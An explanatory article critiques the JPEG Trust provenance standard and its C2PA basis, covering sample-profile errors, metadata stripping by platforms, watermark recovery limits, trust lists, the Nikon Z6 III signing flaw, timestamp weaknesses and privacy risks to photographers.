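# Criticisms and limits of provenance standards: the case of JPEG Trust

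## What does JPEG Trust record, and what does it promise?

JPEG Trust (ISO/IEC 21617) is an international standard for attaching signed statements about provenance to pictures and other media, and for testing those statements against rules that each community writes for itself. Provenance is the history of a file, meaning who or what made it and how anyone changed it afterwards. The standard comes from the Joint Photographic Experts Group (JPEG), the committee behind the JPEG image format. Most of the standard's mechanisms come from C2PA, a specification by an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The public knows C2PA records as Content Credentials.

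### From "fake media" to annotation

JPEG Trust was originally called "JPEG Fake Media". JPEG held its first workshop on the project on 15 December 2020. By 2021 the project's aim, according to Antonio Pinheiro, now the committee's communication chair, was "secure and reliable annotation" of how people create and modify media, in good faith or bad. The original name suggests a different aim, detecting forgeries.

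The August 2025 draft of the standard's second edition (ISO, 2025), which is free to read and is the version quoted below, explains the reasoning. Editing is a normal and legal part of many production pipelines, so evidence that a picture was altered proves little by itself. Creators often need or want to declare what they did, and a shared format lets software read the declaration and detect tampering. The draft still allows a detector's score as one piece of evidence among others. In July 2026, Pinheiro reported in *JPEG Column* that the committee was considering restructuring the series to give detection technologies a separate place.

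The standard's four parts are at different stages. An ISO text goes from committee draft to Draft International Standard, on which national bodies vote, and then to a final draft and publication. Part 1, the core, was sent for publication in October 2024, when Pinheiro, in *JPEG Column*, presented it as a tool to fight fake media and restore confidence in multimedia information. ISO (2025) dates the first edition to January 2025. Part 2, on profiles and reports, was a committee draft in October 2025, according to JPEG (2025), and a final draft by July 2026. Part 3, on watermarks, and Part 4, on reference software, were still Draft International Standards that month.

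The second edition of Part 1 probably came out in late August 2026, although the sources conflict. JPEG (2026) announced in a press release of 8 June that it "was published", but the announcement was probably early. JPEG's undated work plan lists the edition as under development, at stage 50.00, the approval stage before publication, and ISO's undated catalogue entry for the first edition marks that edition as published and due for revision. In July, Pinheiro described the new text as finished and "progressing towards publication". The best evidence for the date comes from two retailers' listings. Normservis' *ISO/IEC 21617-1-ed.2.0* (2026), from Slovakia, gives 26 August 2026 and 73 pages, against 55 for the first edition, and technickenormy.cz's *ISO/IEC 21617-1:2025* (2025), from the Czech Republic, marks the older edition as no longer valid.

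### One photograph, from camera to report

The draft works through an example: a JPEG picture taken with an invented program, Joe's Camera App.

At the moment of capture, the app writes two assertions, each a single statement about the file. The first records an action, "created", with a time (9:00 on 11 February 2023) and a source type, "digitalCapture", which stands for a camera. Other source types cover scans, composites and the output of generative AI. The second assertion is a hard binding, a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash is a short string computed from the data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different string. Because the record will sit inside the file it describes, the hash must skip the record's own bytes, in this example 4,213 bytes starting at position 9,960.

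The app then lists both assertions, each with its own hash, in a structure called a claim, and signs the claim with a private key. The signature comes with a certificate naming the key's holder and the authority that vouches for the holder. ISO also recommends a timestamp from an outside service. The assertions, claim and signature together make a Trust Manifest. This first manifest is called the Trust Declaration, and it needs no assertions beyond the two mandatory ones.

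A second Trust Manifest, signed by the same app, adds the photographer's name (Julie Smith), the city (Beijing), the GPS coordinates and the exposure time (1/100 of a second). All the manifests of one file form its Trust Record. In an ordinary JPEG file, the record goes into metadata segments of at most 64 kilobytes each, so a long record takes up several in a row. It can also be stored outside the file, for instance on a server.

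Someone who receives the picture can open it in a validator, the software that checks such records. The validator first checks the signature on the newest manifest, including its timestamp and any notice that the authority has withdrawn the certificate. It then recomputes the hash of every assertion and compares it with the value in the claim. A single mismatch invalidates the whole manifest. The validator also hashes the file and compares the result with the hard binding.

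Each check produces a status code, and ISO groups these codes with the assertions as Trust Indicators. Trust Indicators can also include ordinary unsigned metadata and anything software computes from the pixels. One of the draft's samples includes a 0.95 probability that AI generated the image.

Up to this point nobody has judged anything. Judgement comes from a Trust Profile, a file of rules that a government, a platform or a single user may write. Each rule is a formula over the indicators, with a sentence to print for each outcome. The draft's sample profile for cameras includes a test of location. Without the long paths that locate each field, it reads:

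```
(GPSLatitude > 20) && (GPSLatitude < 50) &&
(GPSLongitude > 80) && (GPSLongitude < 120)
```

The sample photograph has latitude 39.92 and longitude 116.40, so the formula returns "true". The Trust Report, which lists all such results, then includes the sentence "The GPS information shows that the image was taken inside of China." A profile can also reduce its results to a pass or fail, a score between 0 and 1, or a label, and software can sign the finished report and add it to the Trust Record.

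The formula, though, approximates China as a rectangle. Hanoi and Kathmandu fall inside it, but Shanghai, at about 121.5 degrees east, falls outside, so a correctly signed photograph from Shanghai would be reported as taken outside China. The comment beside the rule describes the location as approximate, but readers of the report see only the printed sentence, which omits that qualification.

A second line of the same sample report wrongly reads "No modifications took place after it was created". The rule behind it searches the indicators for an entry named "manifest", but the photograph's entry is named "manifests", so the search finds nothing and the rule returns "true". With the spelling corrected, the rule would report that someone modified the picture after creation. ISO may have fixed this example before publication. Still, experts on the format wrote this profile, and the report was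 wrong even though the cryptography worked. Newsrooms and ministries that write their own rules will make similar mistakes. Part 2 should help, since JPEG describes it as a catalogue of ready-made pieces for building profiles.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature, with matching hashes, proves that someone with access to a particular key signed exactly these statements about exactly this file, and that neither has changed since. This defeats a common trick in which a forger copies the credit and caption from one picture to another, because the hash in the copied record will not match the new file. A timestamp also makes it hard for signers to deny later that they signed.

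Validation does not prove that a file's statements are true. The sample photograph, for example, carries three dates. Its GPS data point to 22 September 2019, its metadata give 31 August 2022 as the date of creation, and its "created" action is from February 2023. At most one of these can be the moment of capture. Every assertion still matches its hash, and the sample report contains no warning about the dates. The values are obviously placeholders, but a validator would treat a real file with these contradictions the same way. A profile could compare the dates if its author added that check.

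In the draft's list of threats, ISO concedes that a photographer may retouch a picture before sending it to whoever signs it. The signature then covers only the retouched version and "does not authenticate the original". ISO's proposed remedy is for everyone who handles the file to add a manifest at each significant step, and for a profile to require a complete chain where completeness matters. This is only a partial remedy, because the first signer's claims still depend entirely on trust in the signer or the security of the camera.

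The signature also does not show that the scene was real. Elsewhere in the draft, ISO illustrates caption fields with an Agence France-Presse photograph of a television screen showing President Macron giving a New Year address. The caption discloses the screen. The source type "digitalCapture" would be accurate even without that caption, and even if the screen were showing a synthetic video, because the camera would still have captured light from a real screen.

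ISO defines an "authentic media asset" as one that is verifiable or trustworthy or both, and "verifiable" as "able to be checked", so a picture with a false caption and a valid signature counts as authentic. Few newspaper readers use the word this way, and they would infer more from a label that said "authentic" than the software had established. The committee's talk of fighting disinformation should be read with the same caution, since the standard provides accountability for statements. How much disinformation that stops depends on who signs, who checks, and what they do with the results.

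### What comes from C2PA and what JPEG adds

A Trust Record is a C2PA record under another name, and even its outer container has the internal label "c2pa". Unless JPEG Trust specifies otherwise, software can use the data structures of the two interchangeably. Both use the same hashes, signature schemes, validation procedure and method for redacting an earlier assertion. JPEG Trust also adopts C2PA's distinction between the hard binding and the soft binding, which is a watermark or content fingerprint that software can use to find the record after the file's data have changed.

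In its own comparison, ISO lists only two differences between JPEG Trust and C2PA: the Trust Declaration, which C2PA does not have as a separate type, and instructions for embedding records in further JPEG formats such as JPEG 2000. That list leaves out the substantial addition, profiles and reports, which let whoever writes the rules decide the verdict instead of the maker of the validator. JPEG Trust also lets signers encrypt sensitive assertions, and it adds machine-readable statements of rights written in ODRL, a licensing language from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). In one sample, a photographer takes 75% of the royalties and an editor 25%. The draft's permissions for AI training are less distinctive, because they come from the Creator Assertions Working Group, whose assertions plain C2PA files can also carry.

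Most criticism of C2PA therefore also applies to JPEG Trust. A platform that strips C2PA records from uploads also strips Trust Records. A thief who can misuse a camera's C2PA signing key can use the same key to sign a false Trust Manifest. Criticism about who decides which signers are trusted applies only partly, because a profile may apply its own test to the certificate. Profiles also add a weakness that C2PA alone does not have, because their rules can be badly written.

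JPEG Trust also lags behind C2PA. JPEG (2025) aligned the second edition with version 2.1 of C2PA and expected to finish by the end of 2025, but the work took until the following summer, and C2PA has issued later versions in the meantime. The two editions of Part 1 came out about nineteen months apart. At that pace, a correction to C2PA's validation rules will reach C2PA's own users long before it enters the ISO text, and a developer who wants to follow both has to work out which version takes precedence.

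### Who uses it

Because the structures are interchangeable, a file with Content Credentials already holds most of what a Trust Profile needs. JPEG Trust still needs people to write profiles and software that runs them, but it doesn't need new cameras. There is little evidence that people are writing these profiles or the software.

Rixhon (2026), in *Images/JPEG Trust*, presented slides on the standard at a W3C workshop in July. Philippe Rixhon co-chairs the JPEG Trust group and also chairs Valunode, an Estonian company that builds systems for copyright data. The diagrams for two of the music projects in the slides, Artistic Futures and Crescendo, include a Valunode "trust manifest", but the slides give no figures for the projects' files or users. The ultimate objective in the slides is automated licensing and payment, which is a different goal from dealing with fake media. The standard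 has also moved in that direction, adding attribution and intellectual property rights to its statement of scope in the second edition.

The other evidence is the programme of the first JPEG Trust Summit, which JPEG (2026) scheduled for 12 and 13 November at the Alan Turing Institute in London. The listed speakers included people from Adobe, Airbus, the Press Association and the Belgian news agency Belga, which shows interest in JPEG Trust but not use of it. Rixhon and Deepayan Bhowmik of Newcastle University were to walk through "a first deployment" on the first afternoon. On the second day, Frederik Temmermans of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, another co-chair of the group, was to illustrate a talk on user interfaces with "a second deployment". The programme does not identify either deployment or give its size, and all three presenters sat on the summit's organising committee.

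## Does the record survive when a picture is shared?

In the standard's worked example, the recipient opens the same file that the camera app signed. But most viewers see a picture only after a social network or messaging service has processed it, which can separate it from its record.

### Deletion and re-encoding

Some services delete a file's metadata on upload, including the Trust Record. The picture looks the same afterwards, but a validator has no record to check.

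Services also re-encode pictures, which means they decode the upload and compress it again, usually to save space. ISO describes re-encoding as "very common" among online services and gallery applications. The new file looks almost identical, but its bytes differ, so its hash no longer matches the hard binding. If the service kept the record, a validator would report a mismatch, as it would for a forgery.

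Under ISO's draft, a platform that re-encodes a picture would have to validate the existing record and then sign a new Trust Manifest that declares the change, so leaving the metadata alone is not enough. A viewer who can validate only the last signature relies on that signer having checked the earlier ones. Each such platform would have to protect its signing keys, and viewers would have to trust its checks as well as the photographer's statements.

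A record can also disappear before the picture reaches a platform. In Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, an engineer at a North American newsroom described ingestion software that removed C2PA records until the vendor fixed it. In a quick test described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a reporter found that a video from OpenAI's generator Sora kept its Content Credentials when saved with Sora's download button, but not when saved through the browser's menu.

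### What platforms did with signed files

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) is the most direct test of whether platforms keep the record. In October 2025 the newspaper made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. None kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with the note "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to read.

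One clip is a small sample, but the result was the same eight times. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, also help to run C2PA as members of its steering committee.

The online publication Indicator ran larger tests of a different outcome, whether platforms label AI content. In its first audit, also from October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about 33%. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

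These figures do not show how many records survived. A platform can read a record, label the post and then discard the record. It can also read the record and display nothing, which Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator sometimes happens.

*AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from IPTC, the press industry's metadata standards body, attributes the March results partly to companies putting the same information in different places. Google and OpenAI declare AI origin inside a C2PA record, while Meta's generator writes it in ordinary unsigned metadata. LinkedIn apparently read only the C2PA version and Instagram only the unsigned one. Pinterest read both, but it missed Google's C2PA records because Google and OpenAI follow different versions of the specification.

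IPTC recommends that generators write the declaration in both places. That would produce more labels, but anyone can edit unsigned metadata. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that platforms that display such metadata will spread manipulated information.

JPEG Trust could add to the confusion over versions. A platform that misses an ordinary C2PA record from Google may also miss JPEG Trust's Trust Declaration. ISO describes this type of record as compatible with C2PA, but neither the Post nor Indicator tested JPEG Trust files.

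### ISO's remedies and who would have to act

To deal with deleted metadata, ISO's draft relies on an older JPEG specification, ISO/IEC 10918-4, under which software is supposed to retain metadata it does not recognise. This works only if every platform and every maker of editing software complies, and the Post's test suggests that large platforms do not. Under the draft, users should also consider stripped files untrustworthy, which penalises people who did not strip the files themselves.

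Another suggestion is a perceptual hash, a fingerprint computed from how a picture looks, so that a re-encoded copy gives the same or a similar value. The signer would have to compute and register the fingerprint, and someone would have to run a search service that validators can query. ISO lets each signer supply its own algorithm. A picture stripped of its record does not show who signed it, so a validator might have to try every signer's algorithm.

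The draft's remaining suggestion is to keep a copy of the metadata in a separate public or private data store. This preserves the record, but a fingerprint or watermark is still needed to connect it to the picture. Someone must also pay for the store for as long as the picture matters. Elsewhere in the same annex, ISO declares the long-term availability of files and metadata out of scope and the "responsibility of the content holder". A news agency can take on that responsibility, but a freelance photographer may not be able to.

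All three remedies are voluntary, and a platform gains little from adopting them. Legislators have begun to change that.

### Which legal duties are in force

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and is in force. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the resulting dates, which depend on when a generator came onto the market.

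California's duties come from its AI Transparency Act, as amended by the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), and arrive in stages:

| From | Where | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of generators launched on or after that date | Mark output in machine-readable form |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers of generators with over 1 million monthly users | Add a hidden disclosure and offer a free detection tool |
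| 2 December 2026 | EU | Providers of generators launched before August | Mark output in machine-readable form |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Detect and display provenance data, and not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Sites that host downloadable generators | Not knowingly offer generators that omit the disclosure |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Embed the maker, device and time by default |

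In early December 2026, generators must mark their output in both the EU and California, but California's ban on stripping provenance data is still a few weeks from taking effect. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act does not stop platforms from removing the data, because it binds only the provider of the generator. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports similar provenance laws in Utah, for content created after 6 May, and in Washington from February 2027.

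The California ban is the most important of these rules for JPEG Trust. It applies "to the extent technically feasible" and only to data that follow "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". The act defines neither phrase, but ISO is a standards-setting body and C2PA's structures are widely used, so the ban probably protects a Trust Record. However, it does not expressly require a platform to keep the hard binding valid. A platform that re-encoded a picture and left the old record attached would arguably comply, although the record would then fail validation.

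The ban covers digital signatures and "system provenance data", a category that excludes anything reasonably traceable to a particular user. Under the ban, a platform could still remove Julie Smith's name from the record of the draft's sample photograph if it left the signature in place. Simply deleting the assertion containing her name would invalidate the manifest, so the platform would have to use the standard's redaction method, which declares the removal in a new signed claim.

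Public authorities enforce the rules, and Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that private parties cannot sue. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Early compliance with the duties already in force was poor. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found that seven of the providers it examined in August 2026 had no apparent public detector. Of the detectors it did find, only one recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

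### Recovering the record from the pixels

Part 3 of JPEG Trust addresses what happens after a platform has stripped the file. Bhowmik and Temmermans (2026), in *Media Asset Watermarking Use Cases and Requirements*, set out how recovery should work:

1. The signer embeds the Trust Record in the file and stores a copy in an external repository.
2. The signer places a unique identifier for that record in an invisible watermark, a pattern of small changes to the pixels.
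3. A platform deletes the metadata, but the pixels still hold the watermark.
4. A validator extracts the identifier and sends it to the repository.
5. The repository returns the Trust Record.

The signer has to reserve the identifier early. Watermarking alters the pixels, so it must happen before the app computes the hard binding, and the record is not yet final at that point.

Under the requirements, Part 3 must provide ways to signal that a watermark is present, identify the technique, point to a repository, and measure both the watermark's robustness and its damage to the picture, but it does not prescribe an algorithm. Leaving the algorithm open avoids tying an ISO standard to a technique that someone may break next year. But if the signal and the name of the technique are in the metadata, the platform deletes them along with the record. The validator then has to guess which decoder to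 run, and some decoders are private. When the Post ran its test, OpenAI kept the detector for Sora's invisible marks for internal use.

Opening every decoder to the public risks "oracle attacks", in which an attacker uses a detector's answers to learn how to defeat it. Young and colleagues warn of these attacks and recommend extra safeguards before anyone publishes a detector. California's act nevertheless requires free public detection tools.

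### How many bits have to survive

An identifier is useful only if the decoder reads it exactly. If the watermark carries 100 bits and the decoder misreads each bit independently with probability *p*, the chance of reading all 100 correctly is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance is about 37% at an error rate of 1%, and about 0.6% at an error rate of 5%.

Error correction improves these odds greatly. The signer uses some of the 100 bits as check bits, calculated from the identifier, and the decoder uses them to repair mistakes. One standard design, a shortened BCH code, uses 63 check bits and can repair any 10 errors:

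| Bit error rate | Exact recovery without correction | Exact recovery with the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.003% | 58% |

This leaves only 37 bits for the identifier, enough for about 137 billion values. Independent repositories could no longer pick identifiers at random, because after roughly 440,000 pictures, two would more likely than not share one. Some central body would have to allocate them. The alternative is to keep a 100-bit identifier and embed more bits in total, which tends to make the watermark either more visible or easier to damage.

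In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Pixel Seal system to embed a 256-bit watermark in 500 AI-generated images. After ordinary JPEG compression, the decoder misread 0.2% of the bits on average. After a 10% crop or a simulated screenshot, it misread nearly 10% of the bits (about 25) in the worst images.

Nemecek and colleagues still counted every one of those images as a successful detection, because they required only 75% of the bits to match a known pattern. That is a reasonable test for a mark that means "AI made this". Record recovery is harder, since the validator doesn't know the identifier in advance and one uncorrected bit leads to the wrong record or to none. A vendor's high detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well its watermark would work for Part 3.

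The committee has organised its own comparison. The JPEG Trust Watermarking Benchmark, described by JPEG (2026), opened in February 2026 and was due to name three winners on 30 April. Each entry hides a random 100-bit sequence in a set of real and synthetic images. The organisers score image quality with several measures, including PSNR and SSIM, which compare the marked picture with the original. They score robustness by bit error rate after four classes of attack:

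- signal processing, such as noise, blur and changes of brightness
- geometric changes, such as rotation, resizing and cropping
- compression in five JPEG formats, including the AI-based JPEG AI
- manipulation by generative AI

The organisers planned to retest the best entries on unseen images, which guards against tuning to the test set. But Part 3 needs the whole identifier, and an average bit error rate can hide how often part of it is lost. Without error correction, an entry with a 1% error rate would lose nearly two-thirds of its identifiers. The published attack classes also leave out forgery, in which someone copies a genuine watermark onto another picture.

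### Removal, forgery and fingerprints

Watermarks survive routine processing much better than deliberate removal. Young and colleagues cite Fahad Shamshad and colleagues, whose winning entry in a removal contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference removed watermarks almost perfectly with minimal loss of image quality. They also cite Wenkai Fu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that editing with diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, can break watermarks built to survive conventional distortion. The second result matters more for everyday use, because someone retouching a picture with an AI tool could erase the watermark accidentally.

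Even simple edits can stop a detector from recognizing an AI image. According to EBU Spotlight, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal it looks for.

Forgery is the more awkward problem for record recovery. Nemecek and colleagues point to earlier studies in which attackers transplanted watermarks made with open-source tools. If someone moved the watermark of a signed news photograph onto a fake, the repository would return the news agency's genuine record. The hard binding would match neither the fake nor a re-encoded copy of the real photograph, so the validator would get the same result for both, and a person would have to compare the pictures.

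Fingerprints are not embedded in a picture, so there is nothing to remove from it. But different pictures can have similar fingerprints, and attackers can produce such collisions deliberately. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints cannot support high-confidence validation and are expensive at scale, because people must review possible matches. They would reserve fingerprints for forensic teams.

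### Combining the record with a watermark

Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so its researchers have reason to favour the approach, but they are frank about its limits in their report. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a validator could get from a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 support high confidence. In these, either the file still has its record and everything matches, or the watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file. They recommend that public tools show only these results by default and clearly mark any weaker ones.

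The second route gives a high-confidence match only when a picture has lost its record but is otherwise unchanged. If the picture has been re-encoded, the hash will not match. Because re-encoding is so common, many shared copies will fall outside the high-confidence group even when the watermark, the repository and the decoder all work. For those copies, Part 3 offers a good lead to the original record, which is useful to a fact-checker but much less than proof. Touradj Ebrahimi, the convener of the JPEG committee, was too optimistic when he said in JPEG (2026) that Part 3 would help "enable reliable source tracing at a global scale".

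The two signals can also conflict. Nemecek and colleagues attached signed records to watermarked AI images, but the records mentioned only a human edit, not the AI origin. The signatures were valid, and the watermarks still identified the images as synthetic. When the researchers submitted an example to C2PA's public checking tool, it displayed the image as human-edited. The tool warned that it did not recognise the certificate, which the researchers had issued themselves, but it did not check for the watermark.

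The researchers propose checking both signals together and flagging any image whose watermark indicates AI while its record does not. This classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through the simulated screenshot. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the categories were defined by the same two signals that the check uses. An error could arise only if a watermark faded below the threshold, and the study used a single, very robust watermark.

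Still, the check takes little effort, and JPEG Trust is well placed to run it. The requirements for Part 3 call for a way to turn a watermark into Trust Indicators, so a Trust Profile could include a rule that compares the watermark with the declared source type. The result needs careful wording. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a genuine photograph and makes a trivial change with an AI tool, which then adds its watermark. A tool that reads only the watermark may present the whole photograph as AI-generated. If the photograph's original record were attached to that copy, the rule would also find a contradiction. It would then be accurate to report that the two signals conflict, but not that the picture is fake.

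## Who decides which signatures count, and what does signing expose?

Nemecek and colleagues signed their misleading test images with a certificate they had issued themselves, and C2PA's checking tool flagged the certificate as unrecognised. Anyone can make a signing key and a certificate on a laptop, so a validator needs a rule for deciding which certificates to accept.

### How C2PA admits signers

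The certificate authority that vouches for a signer may have a certificate from a higher authority. A validator follows this chain of certificates from the signer until it reaches an authority on its trust list. If it reaches none, the signature may still be mathematically correct, but there is no independent evidence of who made it.

C2PA keeps one trust list for signers and another for timestamp services. According to *Trust lists*, a guide from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the specification, C2PA-certified cameras and programs must sign with a certificate that leads back to the first list, and certified validators must consult that list. A certificate authority can join it by meeting C2PA's certificate policy. The maker of a camera or program applies to C2PA's conformance programme, and C2PA says the product must undergo a security evaluation before it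 can get a certificate from a listed authority. C2PA froze an older, interim list on 1 January 2026, and the certificates on it will gradually expire.

C2PA has done little to evaluate products against requirements it calls "stringent". Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) records that in the first phase applicants only had to declare that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted a quick launch. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, found that the programme certified products without technical review. There is good reason to want outside auditors, because several of the companies that steer C2PA also make products that need its approval.

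### Letting each profile choose

In ISO's draft of JPEG Trust, each Trust Profile applies its own test to the signing certificate. A profile can use C2PA's trust list or name the signers it accepts, since JPEG Trust has no central list of its own. These tests are the draft's only remedy for "impostor signing", its term for the risk that a signer is untrustworthy.

The approach would let a news agency ask its partners to accept its signatures even if C2PA has not admitted the agency's certificate authority. A newsroom could also be stricter than C2PA and accept only signatures from the agencies it buys pictures from.

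But the draft's own example shows how easily such a rule can go wrong. Without the long paths, the sample profile accepts a certificate if its issuer passes this test, where CN is the issuer's name and C its country:

```
(CN = "Alice's Trust Services" && C = "US") ||
(CN = "ЦСК НБУ" && C = "UA")
```

Both conditions compare only text, so a forger could set up a private certificate authority, call it Alice's Trust Services, enter "US" as its country and sign a fake. The profile would then report that the file is "signed with a trusted certificate". A safer rule would also require the certificate to have passed a check against a trust list. The indicators can include that result, but the sample rule does not use it.

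Two profiles can also give different results for the same file. A photograph with a certificate from the Ukrainian authority passes the sample test but would fail a profile that listed only American issuers. Each Trust Report has to name its profile and the profile's issuer, so a careful reader can find out whose rules applied. Most people, though, will see only the result from whichever profile their platform runs.

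ISO expects governments to write profiles too. A ministry could write one that accepts only certificates from a national authority and order local platforms to use it, and foreign reporters' pictures would then fail its checks. This is hypothetical, since so few profiles are in use. But JPEG Trust avoids having a single gatekeeper only by allowing many, and large platforms and states would have most of the power.

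### The Nikon Z6 III

A trust list does not protect against an approved camera signing a picture it did not take. In late August 2025, Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera with firmware version 2.00. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a way to make the camera sign someone else's photograph.

The photographer Adam Horshack took a raw file from a Nikon Z6 III that could not sign images and loaded it onto one that could. An ordinary camera function combined the file with a black frame, which added nothing visible, so the second camera signed the first camera's picture. In Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, Horshack explained that the attack bypassed the cryptography without breaking it, through a feature Nikon had not hardened. Horshack also showed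 how to make the camera sign an AI image.

Nikon paused the service. It also said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. This also affected honest owners, because a signature cannot distinguish their pictures from forgeries made on the same camera model.

Under ISO's draft, people should be able to tell whether someone modified a camera's firmware before it signed a photograph. That would not have helped here, since the camera was running Nikon's official firmware. A Trust Profile would have been more useful after the discovery, because a newsroom could have used it to remove Nikon from its accepted signers the same day, though it would then have rejected genuine Nikon photographs too.

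### Five security goals

Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues gave the signed AI image to two C2PA-certified validators. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

This test was part of the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. One of its authors works at the US National Security Agency, which had helped to write the favourable guidance on Content Credentials that the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published in January of that year. The team studied the specifications, several validators and the conformance programme. They also modelled the core protocols with CPSA, a program that works out the essentially different ways a protocol can run when an attacker controls the messages. They then asked whether C2PA met five goals:

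1. Validators detect tampering with the record.
2. Validators detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
3. The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp.
4. Validators with the same version and trust lists agree on whether a record is valid.
5. Validators detect changes to any part of the file.

C2PA claims only the first two of the five. The researchers added the other three because they consider them essential, so failing those is a gap in the design rather than a failure to do what C2PA claims. They concluded that C2PA fails all five.

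The study did not test JPEG Trust. It covers C2PA versions 2.2 to 2.4, while ISO's draft builds on version 2.1, so a finding carries over only if the draft uses the same mechanism.

JPEG Trust probably shares C2PA's revocation problem. To protect privacy, C2PA makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked. It permits only an online query to the authority about one certificate, which can reveal to the authority that someone is examining a picture signed with it. C2PA forbids validators from downloading a full revocation list and searching it themselves. Golaszewski and colleagues rightly argue that such lists are better for privacy, although the lists could become very long if every photograph had its own certificate. ISO's draft mentions only revocation information "included" with the record. Information stored at signing cannot show that a certificate was revoked months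 later, so a JPEG Trust validator that relied on it would also accept the Nikon forgery.

Timestamps are another shared weakness. The timestamp service signs the camera's signature, but nothing the camera signed refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can remove it and attach another. When the researchers did this, C2PA validators displayed the new date without a warning. An honest service stamps only the current time, so the easiest trick is to make an old picture look new, which is useful to anyone passing off photographs of an earlier war as today's news. The ability to replace timestamps also undermines ISO's claim that a timestamp prevents signers from disputing when they signed.

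JPEG Trust has a partial safeguard because the Trust Declaration must include a creation time that the signature does cover. A profile could compare that time with the timestamp, but a long gap would not prove tampering, since the draft allows a photographer who was offline to add a timestamp later.

The fifth goal fails because C2PA lets signers leave parts of a file outside the hash, as Google's Pixel 10 Pro did with GPS data. Such exclusions are meant to protect privacy by letting owners remove their location later without breaking the signature. But the researchers changed the coordinates, and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location. The researchers recommend handling removals with additional signatures instead.

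How far this affects JPEG Trust depends on who writes the profile. In the draft's camera example, the coordinates are in a signed assertion, so changing them would make the record fail validation. Trust Indicators can also come from a file's ordinary metadata, where the coordinates have the same field name, "GPSLatitude". A profile author who picked the metadata field by mistake would be testing data that anyone can edit.

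Validators' results become Trust Indicators, so if two validators disagree about a file, two people who run the same profile on it could get different reports.

In the study's last example, an image from a pilot programme of the Arizona Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. The C2PA specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera whose record "would remain valid indefinitely". ISO's sample profile would cause the same failure by design, because it rejects any certificate that has expired by the day of the check, even if it was valid when the camera signed.

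Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, and their demonstrations on certified products support that advice. Google has adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA has adopted some in version 2.3 of its specification, but the researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns. JPEG Trust's draft is tied to a version older than 2.3, so it lacks even that version's improvements.

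### What a record gives away

Details that help strangers check a photograph can also help them find the photographer. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (September 2025) notes that some creators want their names on everything they make, while others want to remain anonymous. C2PA asks software makers to let users choose and allows some sensitive data to be redacted, but companies can override that guidance in their products.

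In July 2026, WITNESS, a human rights organisation and C2PA member, examined the danger in more detail in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The report, which about thirty experts reviewed, sets out seven scenarios. Because the scenarios are invented, they show how harm could happen but not how often it does.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes a scenario in which a documentary maker gives her name when she installs editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that stops this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file contains her name.

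The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) defines the feature in this story, and ISO's draft suggests using it to credit creators. The draft's sample includes a name that an outside company has verified from documents. A verified name suits a photographer collecting royalties, but it could be disastrous for a source. As JPEG Trust moves further into rights and payments, software makers will have more reason to turn identification on by default.

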